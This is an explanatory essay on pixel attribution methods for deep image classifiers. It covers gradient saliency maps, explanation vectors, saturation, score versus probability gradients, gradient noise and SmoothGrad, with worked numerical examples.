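# Sensitivity analysis and pixel attribution for deep image classifiers

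## What it means to explain a classifier's decision pixel by pixel

Pixel attribution methods explain what an image classifier did with a single image. The classifier, now nearly always a neural network, takes an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. An attribution method takes the same image and one of those labels, and returns a number for every pixel that estimates how much the pixel mattered to that label. People usually view these numbers as a heatmap over the image.

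*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the attribution method LIME, explains how Google's Inception network classified a photograph containing a guitar. The network's top answer was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32, followed by "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. The blog post *LIME*, from the same year, confirms that the guitar was acoustic, so the top answer was wrong by a small margin. Ribeiro and colleagues attributed the error to the fretboard. But the question of which pixels produced the answer has at least three readings, and a heatmap looks much the same whichever one its maker had in mind.

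### From pixels to a class score

A digital photograph is an array of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, a greyscale pixel is one value between 0 (black) and 255 (white), and a colour pixel is three such values, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). The version of Inception that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) studied in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so its input is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The network's 22 layers turn these into 1,000 numbers, one per label.

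Inception is a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. This produces a stack of new grids, called feature maps. The next layer does the same to those, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a large set of examples correctly. A vision transformer, a newer design, cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, then repeatedly updates each list with a weighted mixture of all the others. For most attribution methods, the difference between the two designs matters less than it might seem, because both are functions from an array of pixels to a list of scores.

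The raw output for a class c, before any conversion to a probability, is its class score, S_c (also called the logit). A last step named softmax turns all the class scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where k runs over all the classes. The ratio of two probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between the two scores. For the guitar photograph, 0.32 / 0.24 is about 1.33, so the score for "electric guitar" exceeded the score for "acoustic guitar" by ln 1.33, or about 0.29. The lead over "Labrador" was about 0.42.

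With softmax, a class probability can rise because the class's own score rose or because the other scores fell. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the score instead of the probability when they searched for the image that best represents a class. In the guitar photograph, a pixel could raise the probability of "electric guitar" merely by lowering the score of "acoustic guitar". An explanation of the probability would count that effect, while an explanation of the "electric guitar" score would not.

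The derivative of an output with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes a little and the others stay fixed. If the derivative of the electric-guitar score with respect to some pixel's red value is 0.02, then raising that value by one step raises the score by about 0.02. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each input number.

Backpropagation computes the derivative of the score with respect to every input number in a single backward pass. Estimating these derivatives by nudging each number in turn and rerunning the network would take more than 150,000 runs for Inception. Backpropagation relies on the chain rule. If raising a pixel by one unit raises a filter's output by 2, and raising that output by one unit raises the score by 3, then raising the pixel by one unit raises the score by 2 × 3 = 6 along this route. Where several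 routes lead from the pixel to the score, their products add up. The calculation starts at the score and moves back one layer at a time, storing the derivative of the score with respect to every number in the layer so that the preceding layer can reuse it. Training uses the same procedure to find out how to change the weights. For attribution, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the pixels.

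### The attribution map

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give a definition that fits nearly all the methods. The network takes inputs x_1, …, x_N and produces outputs S_1, …, S_C. For a chosen class c, an attribution method assigns each input x_i a number R_i. Arranged in the shape of the image, these numbers form an attribution map, which most authors print with red for pixels that raise the output and blue for pixels that lower it. If a method gives three numbers per pixel, one for each colour, a rule such as addition combines them into one.

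Each attribution map is specific to one image and one class. The guitar photograph has a thousand possible maps, one for each class, and the map for "Labrador" may have little in common with the map for "electric guitar". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that attribution methods indicate which input features matter for a prediction, but not necessarily how the network processes them. According to the survey, these methods are useful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient for explaining the internal computation.

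### Three questions a map might answer

Asking which pixels mattered can mean asking where a small change would move the output most, how the output divides among the pixels, or what the output would have been if a particular region were absent.

An example from Ancona and colleagues shows how sensitivity differs from dividing the output among the inputs. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more capital in the second investment. But if the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the resulting $115,000 and the second contributes $10,000, which reverses the ranking. Both rankings are correct, and which one is useful depends on whether the investor is deciding where to put the next dollar or accounting for the money already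 invested.

With images, the sensitivity question is easier to misread than the attribution question. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) phrases the first as "what makes this image more/less a car?" and the second as "what makes this image a car?" *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels to reveal more of the rooster would probably raise the rooster score, so a sensitivity map would tend to highlight the flowers, even though they aren't evidence of a rooster. The sign of a derivative doesn't show whether a region as it stands counts for or against the class, because the gradient gives a direction in colour space in which the prediction rises or falls, as *Evaluating the visualization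 of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out.

One way to explain a classifier's decision is to divide its output among the pixels. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) starts from a function that is zero when the object is missing and positive when it is present, and requires the pixels' shares to add up to the function's value. Real networks rarely output zero when the object is missing, so one has to choose a baseline, a reference image that stands for "no evidence", and divide the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that people do the same when they blame a cause, comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For object recognition, they propose a black image as the baseline.

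The removal question also needs a baseline, because a network must receive a number in every cell of the array and no number means "missing". Common choices are black, grey and a blurred copy of the picture, but none is neutral in every case. For example, painting a region black does little to remove a black guitar case. One must also decide how much to remove at once. Removing a single pixel out of 50,176 seldom affects the result, so many methods work with superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels treated as one unit. LIME, for instance, greys them out.

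A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows how far apart the answers can be. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network with two inputs that computes

f = min(x_1 + x_2, 1)

The input x_1 could represent the body of a guitar and x_2 its fretboard, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. Either part alone is enough for full confidence. When both are present, at the point (1, 1), the sum is 2 but the output is still 1.

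- **Sensitivity:** both derivatives are 0, because a small change to either input leaves the sum above 1. Researchers call this state saturation.
- **Division:** the output is 1 and the baseline (0, 0) gives 0, so there is a whole unit to share. The inputs play identical parts, and an even-handed division gives each of them 1/2.
- **Removal:** setting either input to 0 changes nothing, and setting both to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. The answer depends entirely on whether one removes them singly or together.

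So the same two pieces of evidence get a score of zero, a half, or "nothing alone and everything jointly", and the arithmetic is correct in each case.

Something similar happens in full-sized networks. Sundararajan and colleagues took a photograph that Inception labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938 and found that most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. The output had been most sensitive, in relative terms, to regions that were not needed for the classification. This is one photograph, but they reported that gradients often failed to pick out the relevant pixels in other images too.

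In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a heatmap should come with a statement of what "absent" means and what the comparison is. That seems right, and the toy classifier already shows why such a statement is needed. They also warn against reading attributions as causal effects, which most methods measure only under further assumptions.

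The three questions do not cover everything. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) observes that we can know where the evidence lies, and which edit to the image would change the prediction, without knowing whether we can still control the decision from that location once the visual cue has entered the network's hidden layers. A map may still highlight a location when changing it is no longer enough to change the outcome.

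### Two families of methods, and where they came from

Gradient methods compute attributions from derivatives taken inside the network, so they need access to its weights. They usually finish after one backward pass or a modest number of them. Perturbation methods alter the image, rerun the classifier, and attribute the change in its output to whatever they altered. They work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs, but the reruns can take a long time. Ancona and colleagues mention cases that took hours for a single image.

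The simplest gradient method addresses the sensitivity question, and the simplest perturbation method addresses the removal question, but this pairing doesn't hold for every method. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) distinguishes a plain gradient, which captures how the output responds at the photograph, from a path method, which adds up such responses along a path of images from the baseline to the photograph. The path method therefore divides the output among the pixels, even though it is built from derivatives.

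The gradient family is based on the older idea of the two. Scientists had long used derivatives to see which inputs a model responds to, under the name sensitivity analysis, and Montavon and colleagues list ecological modelling and medical diagnosis among the fields that did so. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) turned the idea into a general way of explaining single predictions. Their "explanation vector" is the gradient of the class probability at the data point being explained. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much. For classifiers that return only a label, they fitted a second classifier to imitate the first and used the second one's gradient.

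Their examples used data other than photographs of objects, including a classic set of iris flower measurements, where the task was to tell *Iris versicolor* from two other species. The explanation vectors showed that *Iris setosa* differs from *versicolor* by having smaller petals, and *Iris virginica* by having larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole data set would have shown that petal size matters, but not that it matters in opposite directions for the two species.

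Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to deep networks four years later. They trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, took the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel, and called the result an image-specific class saliency map. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists later names, including "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map" and "feature relevance".

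"Saliency" is the most confusing of these terms because vision scientists also use it for a theory of human eye movements. Their saliency maps predict which parts of a scene a person will look at first, rather than explaining a classifier's decision. The scientists test these predictions against eye-tracker recordings.

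## The gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel

Simonyan and colleagues derived their saliency map from a classifier so simple that nobody would need a map to understand it. In a linear model, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

S_c(x) = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_N·x_N + b

where x is the image written out as one long list of numbers. The weight w_7 is the amount by which the score rises when the seventh number rises by 1, whatever the rest of the image looks like. The larger the weight, positive or negative, the more that number matters to the class.

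A deep network has no such list, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Close to any given photograph, though, the score changes almost linearly, much as a short piece of a curve is almost straight. The first-order Taylor expansion gives the linear model that matches the network at the photograph x_0:

S_c(x) ≈ w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_N·x_N + b, with w_i = ∂S_c/∂x_i at x_0

The derivatives take the place of the weights, and b is whatever constant makes the two sides equal at x_0.

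The gradient map shows the weights of the linear approximation but omits its bias term, b. In a linear model this matters little, because b is the same for every image. In a deep network, b varies between images and can account for any share of the score, even all of it. Ranking pixels by weight also ignores their values, so a pixel with value 0 can rank high even though it adds nothing to the weighted sum.

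### Computing the map

During the forward pass, the software stores the network's intermediate values, because the derivatives depend on them. Backpropagation to the pixels then starts with a 1 at the chosen class score and a 0 at every other score.

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* describes how each type of layer passes derivatives back toward the pixels. A convolutional layer passes them back through a transposed copy of its filters. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it passes the derivative back unchanged where the input was positive and sets it to 0 elsewhere. A max-pooling layer shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the derivative goes entirely to the position that held that value.

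ReLUs make the gradient discontinuous. Shrikumar and colleagues use the example of a unit that outputs 0 until its input reaches 10, then increases by the same amount as the input. The derivative is 0 at an input of 9.99 and 1 at 10.01, although the output differs by only 0.01. Two almost identical photographs can therefore have quite different gradient maps.

For a colour image, the backward pass computes three derivatives per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three. They reasoned that a large derivative of either sign means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. Because taking absolute values discards the sign, the map does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. The researchers also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each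 photograph.

Later authors combined the three numbers differently. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* tested the maximum and the 2-norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). Montavon and colleagues define the relevance of an input as its squared derivative, R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)².

These choices can change which pixel ranks highest. Suppose one pixel has slopes of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 for red, green and blue, and another has 0.04 for all three. The first pixel ranks higher by maximum absolute value (0.05 to 0.04), but the second ranks higher by 2-norm (0.069 to 0.055). Squaring the 2-norm keeps that order but increases the contrast, so a pixel with ten times the norm gets a hundred times the relevance.

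The squared partial derivatives add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they divide that quantity among the pixels. But the quantity measures how steeply the class score varies near the image, and it can be close to zero even when the classifier's prediction is confident.

### Finding objects without being shown where they are

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps on the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in image recognition. Entrants had to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it, with five attempts per image. Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on image labels, without any boxes.

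To turn a saliency map into a bounding box, they took the pixels above the 95th percentile of saliency as samples of the object's colours, and those below the 30th percentile as samples of the background's. The segmentation program GraphCut used these colours to divide the photograph into object and background. They then drew the box around the largest connected region of object pixels, and repeated the process for each of the network's five most probable classes.

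The method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on bounding boxes. The group's entry from the year before, a fully supervised system without a deep network, had an error rate of 50.0%.

A wrong label counted as an error no matter how good the box was, and the network's top-5 classification error was already 17.7% on the validation images, so the saliency maps caused only part of the 46.4% localisation error. However, GraphCut deserves part of the credit for the correct boxes. The group added it because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, and colour continuity could extend the region to the rest.

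The result is good evidence that large gradients tend to fall on or near the object. It is weaker evidence about what the classifier used. If a network recognised boats by the surrounding water, a map that correctly showed the pixels it relied on would still score badly on this test.

### Explanation vectors

Many of the classifiers that Baehrens and colleagues wanted to explain had no useful gradient, a problem that doesn't arise with deep networks. The output of a classifier that returns only labels is flat almost everywhere, with a sudden step at the boundary between classes. A support vector machine, then a leading type of classifier, does return a continuous value, but in a common version that value approaches zero far from the training data, so its derivative can point the wrong way.

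To build the imitation whose gradient they used instead, they labelled the training points with the original classifier, then estimated the probability of class c at a new point x with a method called Parzen windows:

P̂(c | x) = Σ k(x − x_i) over the points labelled c, divided by Σ k(x − x_i) over all points

The function k is a Gaussian, so every training point counts toward its own label, and nearby points count more. Its width is the only parameter, and Baehrens and colleagues chose the width at which the approximation agreed most often with the original classifier. The derivative of P̂ can be computed from a formula. For problems with several classes, they differentiated the probability that the point does not belong to its assigned class, so the explanation vector points away from that class.

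Baehrens and colleagues tried this on 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits, with a support vector machine that separated twos from eights. The model imitating it gave a different label on only 2% of the test digits. For a two, the explanation vector typically highlighted the missing strokes that would complete an eight. When they moved digits step by step along their vectors, some twos, but not all, turned into eights. The vectors were less distinct on the test digits than on the training digits.

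They acknowledge that the imitation produces identical explanation vectors for any two classifiers that give the same label to every point. If one classifier relied on the top of the digit and the other on the bottom, the method could not reveal the difference.

A classifier that outputs probabilities can be differentiated directly, without an imitation. Baehrens and colleagues did this in their largest experiment, where the model predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations. The experiment used 6,512 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They ranked the substructures by average derivative over the test compounds. Nine of ten substructures that chemists knew to be harmful ranked near the top. Five known to counteract harmful ones had an average rank of 138 out of 142.

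Unlike the ranking, the individual vectors showed that epoxides, one of the harmful groups, had positive derivatives in most compounds but slightly negative ones in almost all steroids that contained them. Chemists had known since 1983 that steroids are immune to the harmful effect of epoxides.

### A variation of the output, not the output

The main objection to sensitivity analysis is that a gradient describes how the output would change but doesn't explain the output itself. In the rooster photograph that Samek and colleagues use, the network based its answer on the red comb and wattle, but a sensitivity map may well highlight the yellow flowers that hide part of the bird.

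This argument about what such a map would highlight stretches the meaning of a derivative. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change to one pixel, whereas replacing petals with feathers is a large, coordinated change to many. Whether tinting the petals slightly raises the rooster score depends on the network. However, Samek and colleagues observed something similar in real maps. In a photograph that GoogleNet, an early version of Inception, correctly labelled "volcano", sensitivity analysis gave large values to plain background such as the sky. Sensitivity maps also did worse in their pixel-removal tests than a method that divides up the output.

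The defence of using the gradient is that sensitivity is worth measuring in its own right. Ancona and colleagues call methods that measure it "local", and methods that measure a feature's effect against a baseline "global". They argue that the two kinds serve different purposes and agree only when the model is linear. A local attribution tells us how to change the input to get a desired change in the output. A chemist wants this information when altering a compound to make it less toxic, as does an attacker looking for the smallest change to a photograph that will make a network misclassify it.

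I think this defence is right as far as it goes, but it concedes the objection for the most common use of heatmaps.

 Ancona and colleagues themselves say that the effect of a feature's presence is usually what people want from an explanation.

### Saturation

The toy classifier f = min(x_1 + x_2, 1) shows the objection most clearly. To match the label "electric guitar", x_1 from here on stands for the fretboard and x_2 for the pickups, the magnetic sensors under the strings.

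Shrikumar and colleagues build this function from a single ReLU:

h = max(0, 1 − x_1 − x_2), f = 1 − h

One can think of h as the remaining doubt. With weak evidence, say x_1 = x_2 = 0.3, the ReLU's input is 0.4. This is positive, so the ReLU's derivative is 1 and each input gets a gradient of (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 1. At (1, 1), the ReLU's input is −1, so its derivative is 0 and both inputs get a gradient of 0.

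The Taylor expansion at (1, 1) is therefore f ≈ 0·x_1 + 0·x_2 + 1. It is exact for small changes; for example, f(0.9, 0.9) is also 1. But because of saturation, the constant b accounts for the whole output, and the map discards b.

The fretboard can get a gradient of 0 even without redundant evidence. At (1, 0), where the fretboard is visible and the pickups are hidden, the ReLU's input is exactly 0. Simonyan and colleagues' rule passes a derivative only where the input is above 0, so the fretboard's gradient is again 0, although removing the fretboard would lower the output from 1 to 0.

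Baehrens and colleagues encountered a milder form of the problem. At the centre of a cluster of points, the probability of the cluster's class can reach a peak, where every first derivative is 0. They suggested using the second derivatives, which show the axis along which the probability falls fastest, but not which direction along it to prefer. This doesn't help on a plateau such as the toy classifier's at (1, 1), where the second derivatives are also 0. Information about the classifier's output immediately around that point can't show that the fretboard and pickups matter.

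### Score or probability

Baehrens and colleagues differentiated probabilities, while Simonyan and colleagues differentiated scores. For a single image, the two outputs always put the classes in the same order, but they can put the pixels in different orders. The logarithm of a class probability is

log P_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k)

and its gradient is

∇ log P_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k

where ∇ stands for the gradient. The last term is the average of all the score gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. A pixel gets credit only for raising the chosen score by more than this average.

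In the guitar photograph, "electric guitar" had a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. Suppose that a fretboard pixel has a slope of 1 for both guitar scores and 0 for every other class score. The derivative of the log probability of "electric guitar" with respect to that pixel is 1 − 0.32 − 0.24 = 0.44, and the derivative of the difference between the two guitar scores is 1 − 1 = 0. If a pickup pixel has a slope of 1 for the "electric guitar" score and 0 for all the others, these derivatives are 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 and 1 − 0 = 1.

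| Output to explain | Fretboard pixel | Pickup pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "electric guitar" | 1 | 1 |
| Log probability of "electric guitar" | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| "Electric guitar" score minus "acoustic guitar" score | 0 | 1 |

The slopes are hypothetical, but the pattern is general. The fretboard helps distinguish a guitar from a Labrador, but not the two kinds of guitar from each other. The score gradient alone cannot show which of these distinctions a pixel helps with.

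Differentiating P_c instead of its logarithm multiplies every entry of the gradient by P_c, which is 0.32 here, so the ranking of the pixels doesn't change.

Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), argue that people who ask why an image belongs to a class usually mean why that class and not another. They propose subtracting a weighted average of the other classes' maps from the chosen class's map, giving more probable classes more weight. For gradients, they prove that this is equivalent to explaining the probability. In the guitar example, the classes other than "electric guitar" have a total probability of 0.68, and "acoustic guitar" has 0.24, so its weight is 0.24 / 0.68 = 0.35. The contrast for the fretboard pixel is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, and multiplying by 0.68 gives 0.44, as before.

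Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the most direct test of this. They took nine trained networks and changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs in small steps, following the sign of the gradient and moving no pixel by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steps along the score gradient raised the class score, while steps along the weighted contrast raised the class probability and the networks' accuracy. These results matched the original paper's, although Eriksson and colleagues had to correct one of its equations and get the true step limit from the original team. Each gradient is thus a good guide to its own output, and a classifier's accuracy depends on the probabilities.

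Probabilities also have a drawback, because the factor 1 − P_c, which was 0.68 in the guitar example, shrinks as the network grows more confident. For the photograph that Inception labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, it is 0.0062. Unlike the saturation of the toy classifier, this doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, because the factor is the same for all of them. But Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn that random irregularities left over from training can easily outweigh a gradient this small.

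Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance of gradient methods varied considerably with the choice of output, and that explaining scores gave better localisation. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the choice as debated, and notes that most of the methods it discusses use scores.

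### Adding the same function to every score

A more basic argument against score gradients comes from Srinivas and Fleuret. Take any function g of the image and add it to all the class scores:

S̃_k(x) = S_k(x) + g(x) for every class k

Adding the same function g(x) to every class score multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax formula by exp(g(x)). This factor cancels, so the network's probabilities stay the same for every image. But the gradient of each score changes by ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function, so one could choose it to make the score gradient for a photograph of a guitar look like a teapot.

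If g has a slope of −1 at the fretboard pixel, the slopes of the two guitar scores there drop from 1 to 0, and those of all the other class scores drop from 0 to −1. A map of the "electric guitar" score is now 0 at that pixel. The other classes have a combined probability of 0.44, so the derivative of the log probability of "electric guitar" is 0 − 0.44 × (−1) = 0.44, the same as before. The difference between the two guitar scores still has a slope of 0.

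Ordinary training does not rule out such a g, because its usual objective, cross-entropy, depends on the scores only through the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could therefore produce networks that behave identically around a photograph but have very different score gradients. One pixel might seem far more important than another in the first network and far less important in the second.

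That proof shows what could happen, but the score gradients of real networks don't look arbitrary. They often trace the object, as the localisation result suggests. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret propose reading a class score as a measure of how typical the image is among images of that class. The score gradient then shows which changes would make the photograph a more typical picture of an electric guitar. Those changes may not involve the features that distinguish an electric guitar from an acoustic one.

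To test the idea, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An extra training objective made one version's scores a better model of what typical images look like, and a different objective made another version's scores a worse model. The first version's gradient maps were clearer and better at identifying pixels that the network did not need. The second version's maps were the noisiest and did worst on this test. Surprisingly, the first version's gradients also identified an ordinary network's dispensable pixels better than that network's own gradients did. So a score gradient can look sensible, and even do well in a test, for reasons that have little to do with how its own network tells the classes apart. These results support their advice to avoid score gradients, although the images were small and the extra objective lowered the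 first version's accuracy by almost six percentage points.

Switching to probabilities removes this freedom, but the gradient is still unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a tiny, rapid ripple can distort it almost as much. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000·x_i) to the log probability changes it by at most 0.001, too little to notice in the network's answers. But the slope of the ripple reaches 1, more than twice the 0.44 of the fretboard pixel. The gradient at a single point is not enough to tell such a ripple from a real trend, which is one reason to average many gradients, as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients do.

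## SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which average many gradients

A typical gradient map shows the rough shape of the object under a scatter of bright dots. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) considers two explanations for the dots. The scattered pixels may matter to the network, in which case the map is correct but hard to read. Alternatively, the derivatives may fluctuate meaninglessly between nearly identical images, which would make the gradient at a single image a poor guide to how the network behaves on similar images.

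"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" tested for fluctuations in the gradient by adding imperceptible noise to a photograph and recording the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values at small steps between the original and the noisy copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the three derivatives changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole gradient.

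### Where the noise comes from

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off. As long as no unit switches, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the gradient stays the same. When a unit switches, a different weighted sum applies. The toy classifier, min(x_1 + x_2, 1), has one ReLU and therefore two pieces, one sloping and one flat. Ten ReLUs allow up to 2^10 = 1,024 on-off patterns. The score is continuous where pieces meet, but the gradient jumps, and ordinary training does nothing to keep it similar from one piece to the next.

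Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, calculated how quickly the correlation between the gradients at two inputs falls as a ReLU network gets deeper. They assumed that each input activates half the units in every layer and that a quarter are active for both. A path through the network contributes to the gradient only if every unit on it is active. If a path is active for the first input, each of its units has a one-in-two chance of being active for the second. The correlation between the two gradients is therefore 1/2^L for L layers, or about 0.001 for ten layers. When they plotted the derivative of a 24-layer network that takes a single number as input, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are uncorrelated.

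Residual networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With the usual normalisation, the correlation in these networks falls only as 1/√L. With suitable scaling, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 at 100 layers.

This analysis covers untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to decrease during training. It shows how depth can produce gradients that look like noise, but not how much of the noise in a trained classifier's map arises this way.

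Some of the noise in a trained network's gradients depends on chance events during training. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of an 18-layer residual network on ten ImageNet classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they received the training images, and their accuracies ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%. For each test image, the researchers treated the average of the 30 gradient maps as the signal and the spread around it as the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio was 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. For a photograph of a golf ball, the area highlighted in a single network's map had almost no overlap with the area highlighted in the average map. Giving all the copies the same starting weights only partly reduced the noise.

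These maps may all be correct, because networks with the same accuracy can rely on different features. The finding matters most to someone who uses a classifier to learn about the world, such as a pathologist who wants to know which tissue features predict the course of a tumour. For that purpose, Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of many networks. Averaging 30 networks improves the ratio by a factor of about √30, or 5.5. The average is less suitable for debugging one particular network, because it also reflects the other 29.

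### Classifiers with cleaner gradients

An adversarial attack makes a network misclassify an image by changing it very slightly, usually with a limit on how much each pixel may change. Adversarial training alters the training images in this way and trains the network to label them correctly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that the gradients of networks trained this way line up with features that matter to human vision, such as edges, without further processing. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that the evidence for this was at first mostly visual.

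Part of the effect follows from the limit on each pixel. Suppose an attacker may move every pixel of a linear model's input by up to ε. The most damaging attack moves each pixel in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and shifts the score by

ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_N|)

Training against this attack therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights, a penalty statisticians have long used to push many weights to exactly 0. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with a close variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the attacks shrink, training selects, from among the most accurate classifiers, one that balances small absolute derivatives against low complexity. In experiments with deeper networks on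 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training against even weak attacks made the gradients sparser with little loss of accuracy. Attacks that limited the overall length of the change, rather than the change to each pixel, did not make them sparser.

So a sparse map partly reflects the rule the attacks followed during training, and sparsity alone does not show that the network has found the right pixels.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose an explanation for why some gradients resemble objects. Natural images are a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays and can be pictured as a thin surface in a large space. They prove that if a model hardly responds to small changes that lead off such a surface, its gradient must point almost along the surface, where changes look like changes to a real picture. They argue that the relevant surface contains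 only the parts of an image that distinguish the classes. In their experiments, robust models responded less to changes off the surface, and models that responded less had gradients closer to those of image generators. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that training classifiers to have aligned gradients made them more robust.

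An adversarially trained network gives a cleaner map, but it is a different classifier from the ordinary network. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared networks on photographs of 257 kinds of object after a style-transfer program had replaced the textures and kept the shapes. Of the photographs that each network had classified correctly before the change, an ordinary network still recognised 16.8%, and the adversarially trained ones between 19.8% and 22.5%. On unaltered photographs, the ordinary network was more accurate, at 83.3% compared with between 65% and 79% for the others. Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because an ordinary network stopped early in training, at 69.0% accuracy, recognised only 9.8% of the altered photographs. Adversarial training had made the networks rely more on shape, and their maps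 showed contours.

These results show that noise isn't inherent in gradients, since a different way of training removes much of it. They don't show that an ordinary network relies on contours hidden by the noise in its gradients. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports that adversarial training made maps sparser and steadier under random noise in the image, but made them change more for a given change in the network's outputs. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on a set of ten ImageNet classes from 96.3% to 70.8%.

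### SmoothGrad

If the slopes fluctuate at random around a photograph, averaging them should cancel the fluctuations and leave the trend. SmoothGrad does this in four steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, or roughly 26 to 51 on the scale from 0 to 255.
2. Make n copies of the photograph and add separate Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in each copy.
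3. Compute the gradient of the class score for each copy.
4. Average the n gradients.

As a formula, with ε_j for the noise in copy j, the map is

M(x) = (1/n) · Σ_j ∇S_c(x + ε_j)

Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change in the maps beyond 50 copies, so SmoothGrad takes about 50 times as much computation as a gradient map. It can also smooth the maps from other gradient methods by averaging them instead of plain gradients.

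SmoothGrad averages out most of the slope of Srinivas and Fleuret's tiny ripple, which swings between −1 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 spreads the copies over dozens of cycles of the ripple, so the average of 50 slopes is typically within about 0.1 of 0. Averaging preserves a steady slope, such as the fretboard pixel's 0.44.

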